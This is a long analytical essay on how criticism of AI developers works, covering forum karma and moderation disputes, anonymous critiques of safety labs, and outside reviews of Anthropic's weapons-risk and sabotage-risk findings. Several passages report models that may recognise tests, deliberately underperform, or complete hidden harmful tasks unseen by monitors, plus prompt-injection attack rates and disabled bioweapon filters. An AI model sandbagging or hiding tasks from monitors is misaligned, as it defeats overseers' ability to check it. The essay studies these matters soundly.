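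Fear of retaliation is easier to document than retaliation itself. Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a Google researcher, had worked on an earlier report comparing the chip method with simulated annealing. According to Chatterjee, he removed his name at the request of his manager, a co-author of the *Nature* paper. In June 2021 he asked for it to be restored, and wrote, "I am afraid of retaliation from my managerial chain". Chatterjee also alleges that Google denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion the next year, and that the manager told him he had spent too much time on "Stronger Baselines" after being advised to work on other things. That remark could have been retaliation or ordinary criticism of an employee who neglected his main job.

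Some people who criticise their employers consider it dangerous. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks, and six of them signed anonymously. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so.

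Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about how often they withhold criticism of a developer. Such a survey would be hard to do well, because the most frightened people might not answer and those with a grievance would be especially likely to. It would also need questions about specific occasions, because researchers may have dropped a critique for lack of time or because they doubted they were right.

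Some critics have found good jobs at other AI companies. Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, hired Mitchell within months of her dismissal. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, after complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Carlini also went to Anthropic after years of breaking other people's defenses. Competition between developers therefore limits how much any one of them can damage a critic's career. But a company has more reason to welcome criticism of its rivals than of itself, and a critic who joins one may find it risky to criticise their new employer.

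## How do AI safety forums treat public criticism?

People who criticise AI safety work often publish on internet forums, where they don't need anyone's permission and the people they criticise may answer within hours. The three main forums are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. LessWrong began as a site about clear thinking and now hosts a lot of discussion about AI risk. Researchers use the Alignment Forum for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them work on AI safety or fund it.

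### Karma, votes and moderators

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users also accumulate karma of their own from votes on what they write, and the more they have, the more their votes count. On LessWrong an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a strong vote, and LessWrong's *Vote Strength* (2024) gives its value at each level, including these:

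| Voter's karma | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

A single strong downvote from someone with 10,000 karma cancels nine newcomers' ordinary upvotes.

The EA Forum adopted karma-weighted voting from LessWrong, and its users argue about whether it is fair to dissenters. *Poll: Should people with more forum karma have more powerful votes?* warns that it could cause groupthink, because people with popular opinions gain karma, use their stronger votes to promote similar opinions, and discourage dissenters from posting again. Defenders usually reply that users with high karma have better judgment and are less likely to be trolls or fake accounts. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user complained that a few heavily weighted votes could quickly bury a reasonable comment deep in a thread. Another replied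 that he mostly agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts, but that is only an impression, and someone who shared the majority's views would be especially likely to have it.

Comments also have a separate agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma. Readers can therefore upvote a critical comment because it is useful and still vote that they disagree with it.

Moderators can warn users, limit how often they comment, or ban them. On LessWrong, authors with enough karma can also ban particular people from commenting on their posts, under a system that *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* introduced in 2018.

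Reputation on these forums may affect jobs and grants, because the field is small and readers of a critique may also hire or fund researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has also recommended grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work. Nobody seems to have measured how often a critical post costs someone a grant. One EA Forum user reported that senior scholars feared losing Open Philanthropy's funding over some critical papers, but the user found their reasons unconvincing and reported the opposite experience with people at the funder.

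### Showing the organisation a draft

Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Run Posts By Orgs*, asked critics to send a draft to the organisation they are criticising, usually a week before publication. Without notice, the staff must either drop other work to reply, perhaps over a weekend, or reply late, when many readers have seen the criticism and moved on. The critic may still refuse to change anything and may publish on schedule even if the organisation asks for more time. His example was a critique of the Happier Lives Institute, whose staff had seen it in advance and published a detailed response at the same time.

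A critic of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, apparently had a similar experience in 2025. One of the model's developers agreed with some of his objections and promised several changes to the write-up.

The strongest objection came on LessWrong, where Kaufman had also posted *Run Posts By Orgs*. A commenter argued that many critics fear retaliation and are also afraid to say so. If these critics publish without giving notice, readers may accuse them of breaking the rules, and they can defend themselves only by admitting their fear. The commenter guessed that requiring notice would have made two valuable critiques about 40% more likely to appear a year late or never. Kaufman then added an exception for anyone who expects retaliation or has had a bad experience with the organisation, and the commenter said that it helped a lot.

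Sarah Levin, replying on the EA Forum, thought that organisations should first show that they respond well to criticism. She would send a draft to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, because it had celebrated critics and paid them prizes. She would not send one to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, because by her account it had once broken a confidentiality request to prepare its answer to a critic.

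Giving people notice before publishing criticism of them takes time even when nobody is hostile. Elizabeth, a forum user who had been wary of the practice, wrote to 12 email addresses about a single draft. *Productive criticism* mentions several critics who were drawn into long private exchanges with the people they criticised, and suggests that some critiques never appear as a result. Kaufman conceded that some people, possibly including himself, will not finish a post if they can't publish it straight away.

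Kaufman and his opponents disagreed partly about how readers behave. One opponent thought that somebody about to donate $100,000 because of a blog post would surely check for a reply first. Kaufman answered that most of the damage is more gradual. His view of an organisation comes from many things he has read over time, and he thought checking hundreds of posts for updates would be too much effort for an informal recommendation.

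Within a day, his post had 171 karma and 5 comments on the EA Forum, compared with 19 karma and 69 comments on LessWrong. One reader suggested that EA Forum users were tired of accusations based on flimsy evidence. The EA Forum's moderators now encourage critics to give advance notice but do not require it.

Advance notice matters more for accusations of misconduct than for refutations. *Poll: Advance Notice of Critical Posts*, which an EA Forum user ran, covered only criticism that could materially damage a reputation if people read it without a response. It generally left out mere disagreements, and it also excluded replies to something the organisation had recently published. Under those definitions, a critic who refutes a safety claim in a new system card would owe the developer no notice. He might still want to give it, since the developer could find a mistake in his argument.

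### The anonymous critics of Redwood and Conjecture

In 2023 two researchers calling themselves Omega began *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, a series on organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. One had worked in technical AI safety for over four years and the other was junior. They wrote that they would have liked to sign their names but thought it "professionally unwise". They also warned readers not to assume that Omega had nothing to gain.

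Omega's first critical post was about Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021. Redwood had ten researchers, and about ten people had already left through layoffs and other departures. Omega complained that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers and had changed its research agenda several times. Omega spent at least 50 hours on the post and had apparently shown it to people at Redwood but not to outside reviewers.

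Readers soon found problems in *Critiques of Redwood Research*. Omega had claimed that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood far more than any other nonprofit laboratory it funded. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy while it was a nonprofit, 50% more than the figure Omega gave for Redwood. The same reader rejected Omega's view that four years at OpenAI was comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Another reader wanted concrete proposals as well as complaints. Omega accepted that outside reviewers would have caught some of these faults, and planned to use such reviewers in future.

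The next critique was of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Omega doubted its prospects partly because its staff, including its leaders, had a limited research record. Two of the comments in which Omega defended the critique on LessWrong had karma scores of 2 and −3, and both had agreement scores of −5. These scores are too small to show much about the community, but the comment with 2 karma shows how the separate agreement vote lets readers disagree with a comment without pushing its karma below zero.

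A user called Oli, apparently Habryka, disagreed strongly with both critiques but offered to give feedback on Omega's future posts. He told Omega that he wanted more people to examine organisations in the field, especially since FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange owned by one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud in 2022.

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* called for Omega to disclose its members' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It argued that anonymity is sometimes justified, as with whistleblowers, but that organisations have a right to face an accuser who suggests they should stop hiring or raising money. The worry is reasonable because an anonymous critic could work for a competitor. But in such a small field, a full list of affiliations might identify the critics almost as surely as naming them.

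Some critics also have legal reasons to hide their names. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post about accounts that people create to hide their identity, argues that if these users' fears are justified, the community should fix the cause. It also accuses some of them of cowardice.

Anonymity matters less when readers can check a criticism themselves. Omega's claim about funding turned out to be wrong, and readers could check it without knowing who had made it. When an anonymous critic says a manager bullied someone, readers have to judge whether to trust the source because they can't check the claim. A refutation that comes with data and code loses little credibility by being anonymous.

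In the earlier formula for a critic's payoff, anonymity reduces the expected retaliation but also removes most of the credit, because the critic cannot cite the work in a job application. Omega's two members gave up that credit for at least 50 hours of work, so they must have had some motive besides reputation.

### The claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced that a suitably prompted language model could predict the future at a superhuman level. A Twitter thread about their paper got over 500,000 views within two days, according to *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. In that post, nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) criticized this paper and three others with similar claims, arguing that all four had presented their results carelessly and misled the public.

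The Brier score measures forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Center's researchers had tested their system on questions whose answers were already known. This saves months of waiting, but the system may find the answer in its training data or in a web page written after the event.

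Even a little of this leakage can reverse a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers where lower is better, that a model scores 0.20 on questions it has to predict, while people score 0.16. If a quarter of the test questions leak and the model answers those perfectly, its average falls to three quarters of 0.20, or 0.15, and it appears to beat people although it predicts worse than they do.

The argument was spread across several places. One of the researchers replied that he had screened for leakage more carefully than his critics assumed. An EA Forum user thought the original report should have described that screening. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, defended the word "superhuman" in the comments on a prediction market. Another reader asked whether a crowd of 20 forecasters was large enough to be a fair benchmark.

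The critics disclosed that they worked for FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting and similar research. They said that if simple programs built on a language model really forecast better than people, much of their work would become obsolete. Their jobs gave them a commercial reason to attack the claim, but also the expertise to do it. Their post scored 182 on LessWrong, a good reward by the forum's standards. Half a million people might already have seen the claim it refuted, which fits critics' usual preference for visible targets.

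Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* later accepted developers' claims that their systems were beating prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins. If the developers are right, AI forecasters have since overtaken strong human ones. But in 2024 the critics had disputed the evidence for particular systems, and the success of later systems can't make that evidence stronger.

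### What a persistent critic costs

In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's most persistent critics, for three years. He wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

Habryka's main complaint was that criticizing takes less effort than responding. A critic can ask "What do you mean by this?" in a minute, but the author may need much longer to answer, and may look evasive if he doesn't. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long as the comment. That time isn't necessarily wasted, since one answer may help hundreds of readers who had the same question.

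Achmiz believed that authors should answer simple requests for a definition or an example. He had written that if an author ignores one, readers should conclude that the author is ignorant. Habryka said that LessWrong had no rule requiring authors to answer. But the author of a new post doesn't know that, and sees only an upvoted question that seems to demand a reply. Habryka suspected that by the third or fourth reply in a thread, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users who took a strong interest in Achmiz's comments, though he admitted that he had not looked at the voting data.

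In 2018, Benjamin Hoffman posted an essay on how to explain things, using yeast as his example. Achmiz quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." He later disputed Hoffman's claim that the explanation would enable a reader to make cider. Habryka presents the exchange as an example of sneering that wore an author down. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a rebuttal that a friend of Achmiz posted in May 2026, replies that Habryka never asked whether Achmiz was right about the cider. It argues that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out the flaws, and that authors who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their own posts.

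The rebuttal is right that moderators who judge tone but not substance may punish people for being correct. But a correct comment can still do more harm than good, for example by starting a long argument about a minor point. In the discussion of *Banning Said Achmiz*, one user asked whether institutions known for intellectual progress generally have a culture of harsh criticism, and thought the answer could change minds on both sides. Another was sure that they don't, and that people can criticise clearly and honestly without being unpleasant, but neither user offered much evidence.

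Moderators had tried milder measures first. In 2023 Raymond Arnold's *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* named Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, who had been arguing with each other, as the two users who drew the most complaints. Arnold then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. He thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable, including his first few on a post, and that the harm came from long exchanges. That suggests a permanent limit on replies, which would have kept the useful comments. Habryka says that after a few better months, Achmiz went back to calling for authors to be censured for using their moderation tools. Achmiz denies ever calling for this, and proposed other solutions, such as a way for users to ignore each other.

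Habryka also argued that moderators should punish misconduct more harshly when it is hard to detect. If someone gains *g* from it and moderators catch him with probability *p*, the punishment must be greater than *g*/*p* to deter him. For a gain of 2 units and a one in ten chance of being caught, that is more than 20 units. A commenter objected that moderators also make mistakes. If they wrongly punish a harmless critic 5% of the time, and the punishment is 20 units, he loses 1 unit on average, which may be more than he gains from commenting. Habryka agreed that the calculation should allow for this.

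Some people said they would participate more without Achmiz. One former reader said fear of Achmiz accounted for about an eighth of his decision to leave, and Sabien had once published an essay elsewhere to avoid him. Others valued Achmiz as one of the few people willing to say that a popular post made no sense, and at least one regular commenter quit in protest. Nobody has published a count of how many authors or critics arrived or left because of the ban.

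### The reward for a critical comment

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong user, responded to the ban by calling criticism "a pretty thankless job" that people do mostly for status. If a critic correctly points out a fatal flaw in an ordinary post, readers downvote the post and soon forget both it and his comment. If he is wrong, the post stays popular and his embarrassing comment stays below it. An author with a good new idea, by contrast, may be known for it for years. In the earlier table an unsuccessful critic earned nothing, but on a forum he may lose standing.

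Dai observed that asking a clarifying question is safer, because the critic loses little if the author has a good answer. But Habryka had banned Achmiz partly for asking questions that could be either curiosity or an attack. The forum's rewards therefore encourage the style of criticism that its moderators find hardest to deal with.

Habryka replied that a critic can turn a good comment into a post of his own. He said that LessWrong's second most upvoted post of all time was a critique of this kind, written in response to the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another user said he already got enough status from criticism and would not change his behavior. Both examples are encouraging, but few critics can expect as many readers as someone who responds to Yudkowsky.

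Judging by the available scores, readers often seem to welcome critical posts. *Criticism of work in effective altruism*, an EA Forum list, includes critical posts and questions on topics ranging from nuclear risk to a $16.7 million AI safety grant. Seven consecutive entries scored between 32 and 142, with a median of 61. This sample is tiny, and it doesn't show how other posts by the same authors scored or include critiques that people decided not to write. Ben West had the impression that people doing effective altruist work got too much criticism relative to praise, and suggested giving them awards.

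### The 2022 criticism contest

In 2022, effective altruists ran a contest that paid for criticism. Lizka, Joshua and Fin argued in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* that good criticism was probably undersupplied relative to its value. *Announcing a contest* offered top prizes of $20,000. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries, or about $350 per entry. If each entry had taken 50 hours, like Omega's post on Redwood, the average entrant would have earned about $7 an hour. Most entries probably took less time, but it is unlikely that many people entered for the money alone.

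A judge who read 170 entries to the effective altruism (EA) criticism contest reported in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that they contained dozens of new points, though most people repeated old ones. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but asked which kinds they had signalled they would not reward. Critics of the contest suspected it favoured criticism that would improve the movement's projects without threatening its assumptions.

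In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he had expected someone to argue that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off challenges to their whole approach. He deliberately argued the opposite, that sweeping criticism can be more comfortable for them. An organisation can applaud a speech about its blind spots without changing anything, but this is harder to do when someone shows that a particular number is wrong.

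## How much public scrutiny do frontier safety claims receive, and who supplies it?

Some of the most important safety claims contain no specific number that a critic could show to be wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It summarises its reasons on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Customers and governments have good reason to care whether this conclusion is right, but an outsider would find it very hard to refute.

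### What a critic would need

The critic would first have to establish what the claim rules out. Anthropic defines the threshold, which it calls CB-2, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released earlier that month. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. A well-funded team could then do with the model what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

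Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people develop weapons by having them develop one, so Anthropic relies largely on expert opinion. Specialists worked through weapons scenarios with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 and had the same weaknesses. Both had few new ideas, sometimes misreported papers because they relied on the abstracts, and made mistakes that users without the relevant expertise missed.

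The results of two automated tests are more worrying. In one, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and then design better ones. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as the best of 57 people who had taken the same test, all recruited from the top of the American job market for this work. It also passed the mark Anthropic had set for the second test. Anthropic treats such results as necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2, which is reasonable, since designing a sequence is only one step towards a weapon. But the definition of CB-2 doesn't specify what combination of ratings and scores would be sufficient, so a critic can't simply produce the result that would show the model has crossed it.

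Anthropic's finding about AI research is more specific. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems the company's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. The test is private, but an outsider who obtained it would at least know what result to look for.

The wording of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic adopted the current wording when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, and called the change a clarification. A critic who had spent months gathering evidence under the old wording might have had to start again.

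The critic would then need the test data. Anthropic's partner in the RNA test has not published the sequences, to keep them out of models' training data, and publishing the weapons scenarios could help somebody build a weapon. These are good reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the ratings. A reader can still object that there were very few raters. If one in five qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, the chance that none of three chemists would do so is 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 11% for ten chemists.

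The critic also couldn't rely on the public version of Opus 5.5, because Anthropic blocks some biology requests to it. A refusal wouldn't show what the model could do without the safeguards, and trying to get around them would violate the terms of service. Anthropic's experts generally used an earlier version with the safeguards removed, which isn't available to the public.

Even with full access, a critic would need a team. Anthropic and its partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. If all nine participants worked the whole time, that is 144 hours of work, not counting grading. Carlini broke the published CCS detector in 142 minutes, about a sixtieth of that time.

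| What the critic needs | Academic image defense | Opus 5.5 weapons finding |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Stated accuracy within a stated limit | A judgment about replacing rare experts |
| Test data | Public image collections | Unpublished sequences and scenarios |
| Model access | Code to download | A version without safeguards |
| Expertise | Machine learning | Machine learning, biology, chemistry and weapons defense |
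| Time | Hours or days for an expert | Probably months for a team |
| Proof others can check | Anyone can rerun the attack | Partly too dangerous to publish |

A critic could still fairly use Anthropic's own evidence to argue that the model had largely replaced scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. In the crop disease exercise, two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists mostly overcame their lack of specialist knowledge, but replies that specialists noticed technical problems the model had missed. Protecting a crop is also a different task from making a weapon.

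Some outsiders have reviewed the public evidence for Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the finding might depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had not described any independent check. They also suspected that the model could have done better on the RNA test with more compute. These criticisms are useful but don't show that the finding is false.

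An independent check would be valuable partly because Anthropic uses this finding to support others. It reasoned that because more capable models, including Opus 5.5, had not crossed CB-2, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had not either. Its case for Opus 5.5 depends on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, so an error in the Mythos 5.1 judgment could affect four system cards. In June, Anthropic called the decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic applies its stricter biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 anyway, which limits the harm if the finding is wrong.

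### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Critics can do much more when the developer shows them unpublished evidence. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports with this kind of access. The first, a practice run, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen the unredacted report and agreed with its assessment.

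METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in the argument weak. Its main objection was that the model might have realized Anthropic was testing it and behaved better than usual. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and suspected more.

METR's third review was much harsher. Anthropic had claimed very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on.

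METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the company's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of its tests of how well models work on their own. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have had to choose "unlikely", so even a unanimous result would not show that the chance was very low.

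Five of the sixteen employees in Anthropic's survey did not at first put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought Anthropic should have reported this and said that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their minds, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's title and wording could have encouraged answers that made the model look less capable.

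METR had two objections to the argument itself. Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that AI research would be automated first. It had also considered only full automation, though progress could still speed up dangerously if models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

A careful outsider could have made both of these objections after reading the published report. But METR learned of the mistake about the fifth employee only from its correspondence with Anthropic. Finding that kind of error requires someone whose questions the company has agreed to answer.

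METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions partly because of evidence from outside the reports. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR also said in the earlier review that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Months of heavy use without a reported failure are better evidence than a lack of objections to a little-read paper, but only for failures that users would notice.

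As conditions of access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or ask for redactions. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared. The review took about nine weeks, from March 6 to May 8, 2026. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

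### Challenges from published documents

Most outside critics must rely on what companies publish. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities. He complained that they seldom explained how strong results, especially in biology and hacking, could show that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI's o3 did well on all four biology tests the company reported, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its high-risk threshold but had not crossed it, and did not explain what results would have changed that conclusion.

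Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had not got the best performance out of their models. A tester who gives a model poor tools or too little time may mistake a bad setup for a lack of ability. The corresponding mistake in academic research on defenses is to test a defense with a weak attack, which a critic can correct by running a stronger one. Stein-Perlman could point out the problem but, as he complained, the companies did not share enough for outsiders to tell how serious it was.

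*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what three model reports from spring 2025 disclosed about chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. It recommended more transparency where the reports gave little detail. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared system cards from several companies and argued that these documents now make models publicly accountable, even though the evidence that matters most to a release decision may stay inside the company.

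*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that some of the card's main results depended on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. But it found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about how its models compared with others and whether their training data included test questions.

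Redwood Research, the nonprofit that Omega had criticised in 2023, challenged the tests that companies use to judge whether a model would act against their wishes. It argued that these tests are less reliable than the companies' reports suggest, because a model may recognise a test, have abilities the testers miss, or deliberately do badly. This criticism bears on Anthropic's claims about Opus 5.5. On one test, the model completed a hidden harmful task undetected 49% of the time when an automated monitor could not read its reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning almost always caught the model, and Anthropic says its monitors do read it in practice. If the tests understate what the model can hide, this result is less reassuring than it appears.

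Critics also challenge claims that models are dangerous. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research into whether AI systems are "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers read too much human thought into the animals' behaviour and relied on anecdotes. They wanted scheming research to have a clearer theory and better experiments.

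Summerfield and eleven colleagues all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so it would be hard to accuse them of indifference to the risks. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind made a similar complaint in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, saying that most scheming papers "skip basic scientific rigor". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed the method as designed to win headlines. Poor evidence of scheming doesn't show that models are safe, and Summerfield and colleagues asked researchers to improve this work rather than do less of it.

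### Nine challenges compared

The table lists these challenges. It is a sample that favors documents that are easy to find. A dash means the answer is unclear.

| Claim | Critic | Access | Who paid | Finding | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports show that models are not too dangerous | Stein-Perlman, June 2025 | Public reports | — | Reports mostly fail to support this | — |
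| AI systems may be scheming | Summerfield and colleagues, July 2025 | Published research | UK government | Too much anecdote, too little theory | No single developer; a Google DeepMind employee made similar complaints |
| Reports describe chemical and biological tests adequately | *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, October 2025 | Public reports | — | Some reporting is limited | — |
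| Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little sabotage risk | METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report | Nonprofit employer | Agreed | Published the review with the report |
| Opus 4.6 poses very little sabotage risk | METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report | Nonprofit employer | Agreed, but some steps are weak | Sent METR a revised report |
| Opus 4.6 poses very little risk from automated research | METR, May 2026 | Unpublished evidence | Nonprofit employer | Evidence inadequate, conclusion accepted | METR expected a correction to the survey summary |
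| Results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Simula, 2026 | Public card | Research institute | Outsiders can't repeat some results | — |
| Tests of models' intentions are reliable | Redwood Research | Published reports | Nonprofit employer | Less reliable than companies suggest | — |
| System cards account for release decisions | Samadi, June 2026 | Public documents | — | The decisive evidence may stay private | — |

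At most three of the nine challenges came from people working for reputation alone, and possibly none did. Employers paid for the other six, and METR paid for three of those. Academic attack papers also come from salaried people, but a professor or doctoral student usually chooses the target. By contrast, a METR employee reviews an Anthropic report because the two organizations have agreed to the review.

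The unclear cells are a problem in themselves, because readers need to know who paid a critic and what the critic was allowed to see. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type of access. METR did much better when it disclosed Anthropic's veto.

None of the nine critics showed that a developer's conclusion was false. Those who worked from public documents argued that the conclusions lacked support, while METR, which had better access, criticised the arguments but accepted the conclusions. The conclusions may have been right, or the people best placed to overturn them may have seen mainly what the company chose to share. The table alone isn't enough to tell which, though METR's tests of Opus 4.6 support the first explanation for that model.

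All nine critics mainly examined arguments and reporting, whereas people who break academic defenses test how models behave. The difference partly reflects the sample, since a search for challenges to written claims will find people who read documents. Other critics also study model behavior. METR and Redwood reported in August 2026 on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the UK institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra in September. The group that broke most of twelve language model defenses in 2025 also tested behavior.

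Developers report some tests of behavior in their system cards. For one such test, Gray Swan, an outside security company, worked with British and American government bodies to build a benchmark that measures how easily hidden instructions in an email or web page can hijack a model. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 83.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. Such a claim has a clear measure of failure, but it concerns how the model behaves under attack, and critics could refute it without addressing the argument about weapons.

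Anthropic is also the sole target in four of the nine rows. It publishes long reports and lets METR read more than the public can, so critics have more to work with. The count therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's claims are worse than other companies'. Readers who judge companies by how many criticisms they attract will reward the secretive ones.

### Claims that nobody outside could check

No critic in the table tested whether a developer's safeguards were running. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where outside workers help improve the models. That traffic came to around 133 million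 exchanges, and about 50,000 people had access to the platforms.

Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. An outsider who tested the public model during those eleven months would have met working filters and had no reason to suspect a gap elsewhere. Even a critic with the expertise to challenge the CB-2 finding would have missed the gap, because only someone who could inspect the company's systems would know which traffic passed through the filters. METR's argument from months of uneventful public use would not have exposed it either.

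Some claims in the same system cards are easy to check, but nothing in the sample challenges them. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 treated opposing political views even-handedly 97.9% of the time when developers used it directly. The company has published the test, which consists of 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives. Anybody can pay to use the model. Another Claude model graded the answers, so an outsider could learn something by having people or a rival company's model regrade them. A critic could probably do this in a few days.

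Such a claim is much more like an academic defense than the weapons finding is. Critics who prefer easy targets are therefore likely to challenge it first, although an error about weapons could do far more harm.

### What happens to unpaid watchdogs

Apparently nobody has tracked how long unpaid projects to monitor AI companies last, so the only evidence is individual cases. The Midas Project struggled to get insurance after OpenAI subpoenaed it. Stein-Perlman's analysis is still online, but it covers reports from before June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models they describe several times.

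Most volunteers could not keep up with the reading alone. Between July and early October 2026, Anthropic released five system cards, covering Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and its twin Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and Haiku 5.5. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long. If a volunteer spent 50 hours on each card, as Omega did on its post on Redwood, the five would take 250 hours. A volunteer working ten hours a week would have about 130 hours in those three months, and so would fall behind even if they read only Anthropic's cards.

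Volunteers could reduce the work by checking only what has changed or by each taking one subject. They would still have trouble getting credit, because a critique of a system card goes out of date when the next model appears. Carlini and Wagner could collect citations for years because people kept using their attacks. A reader interested in Opus 5.5 has much less use for a critique of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even if Anthropic has repeated the mistake.

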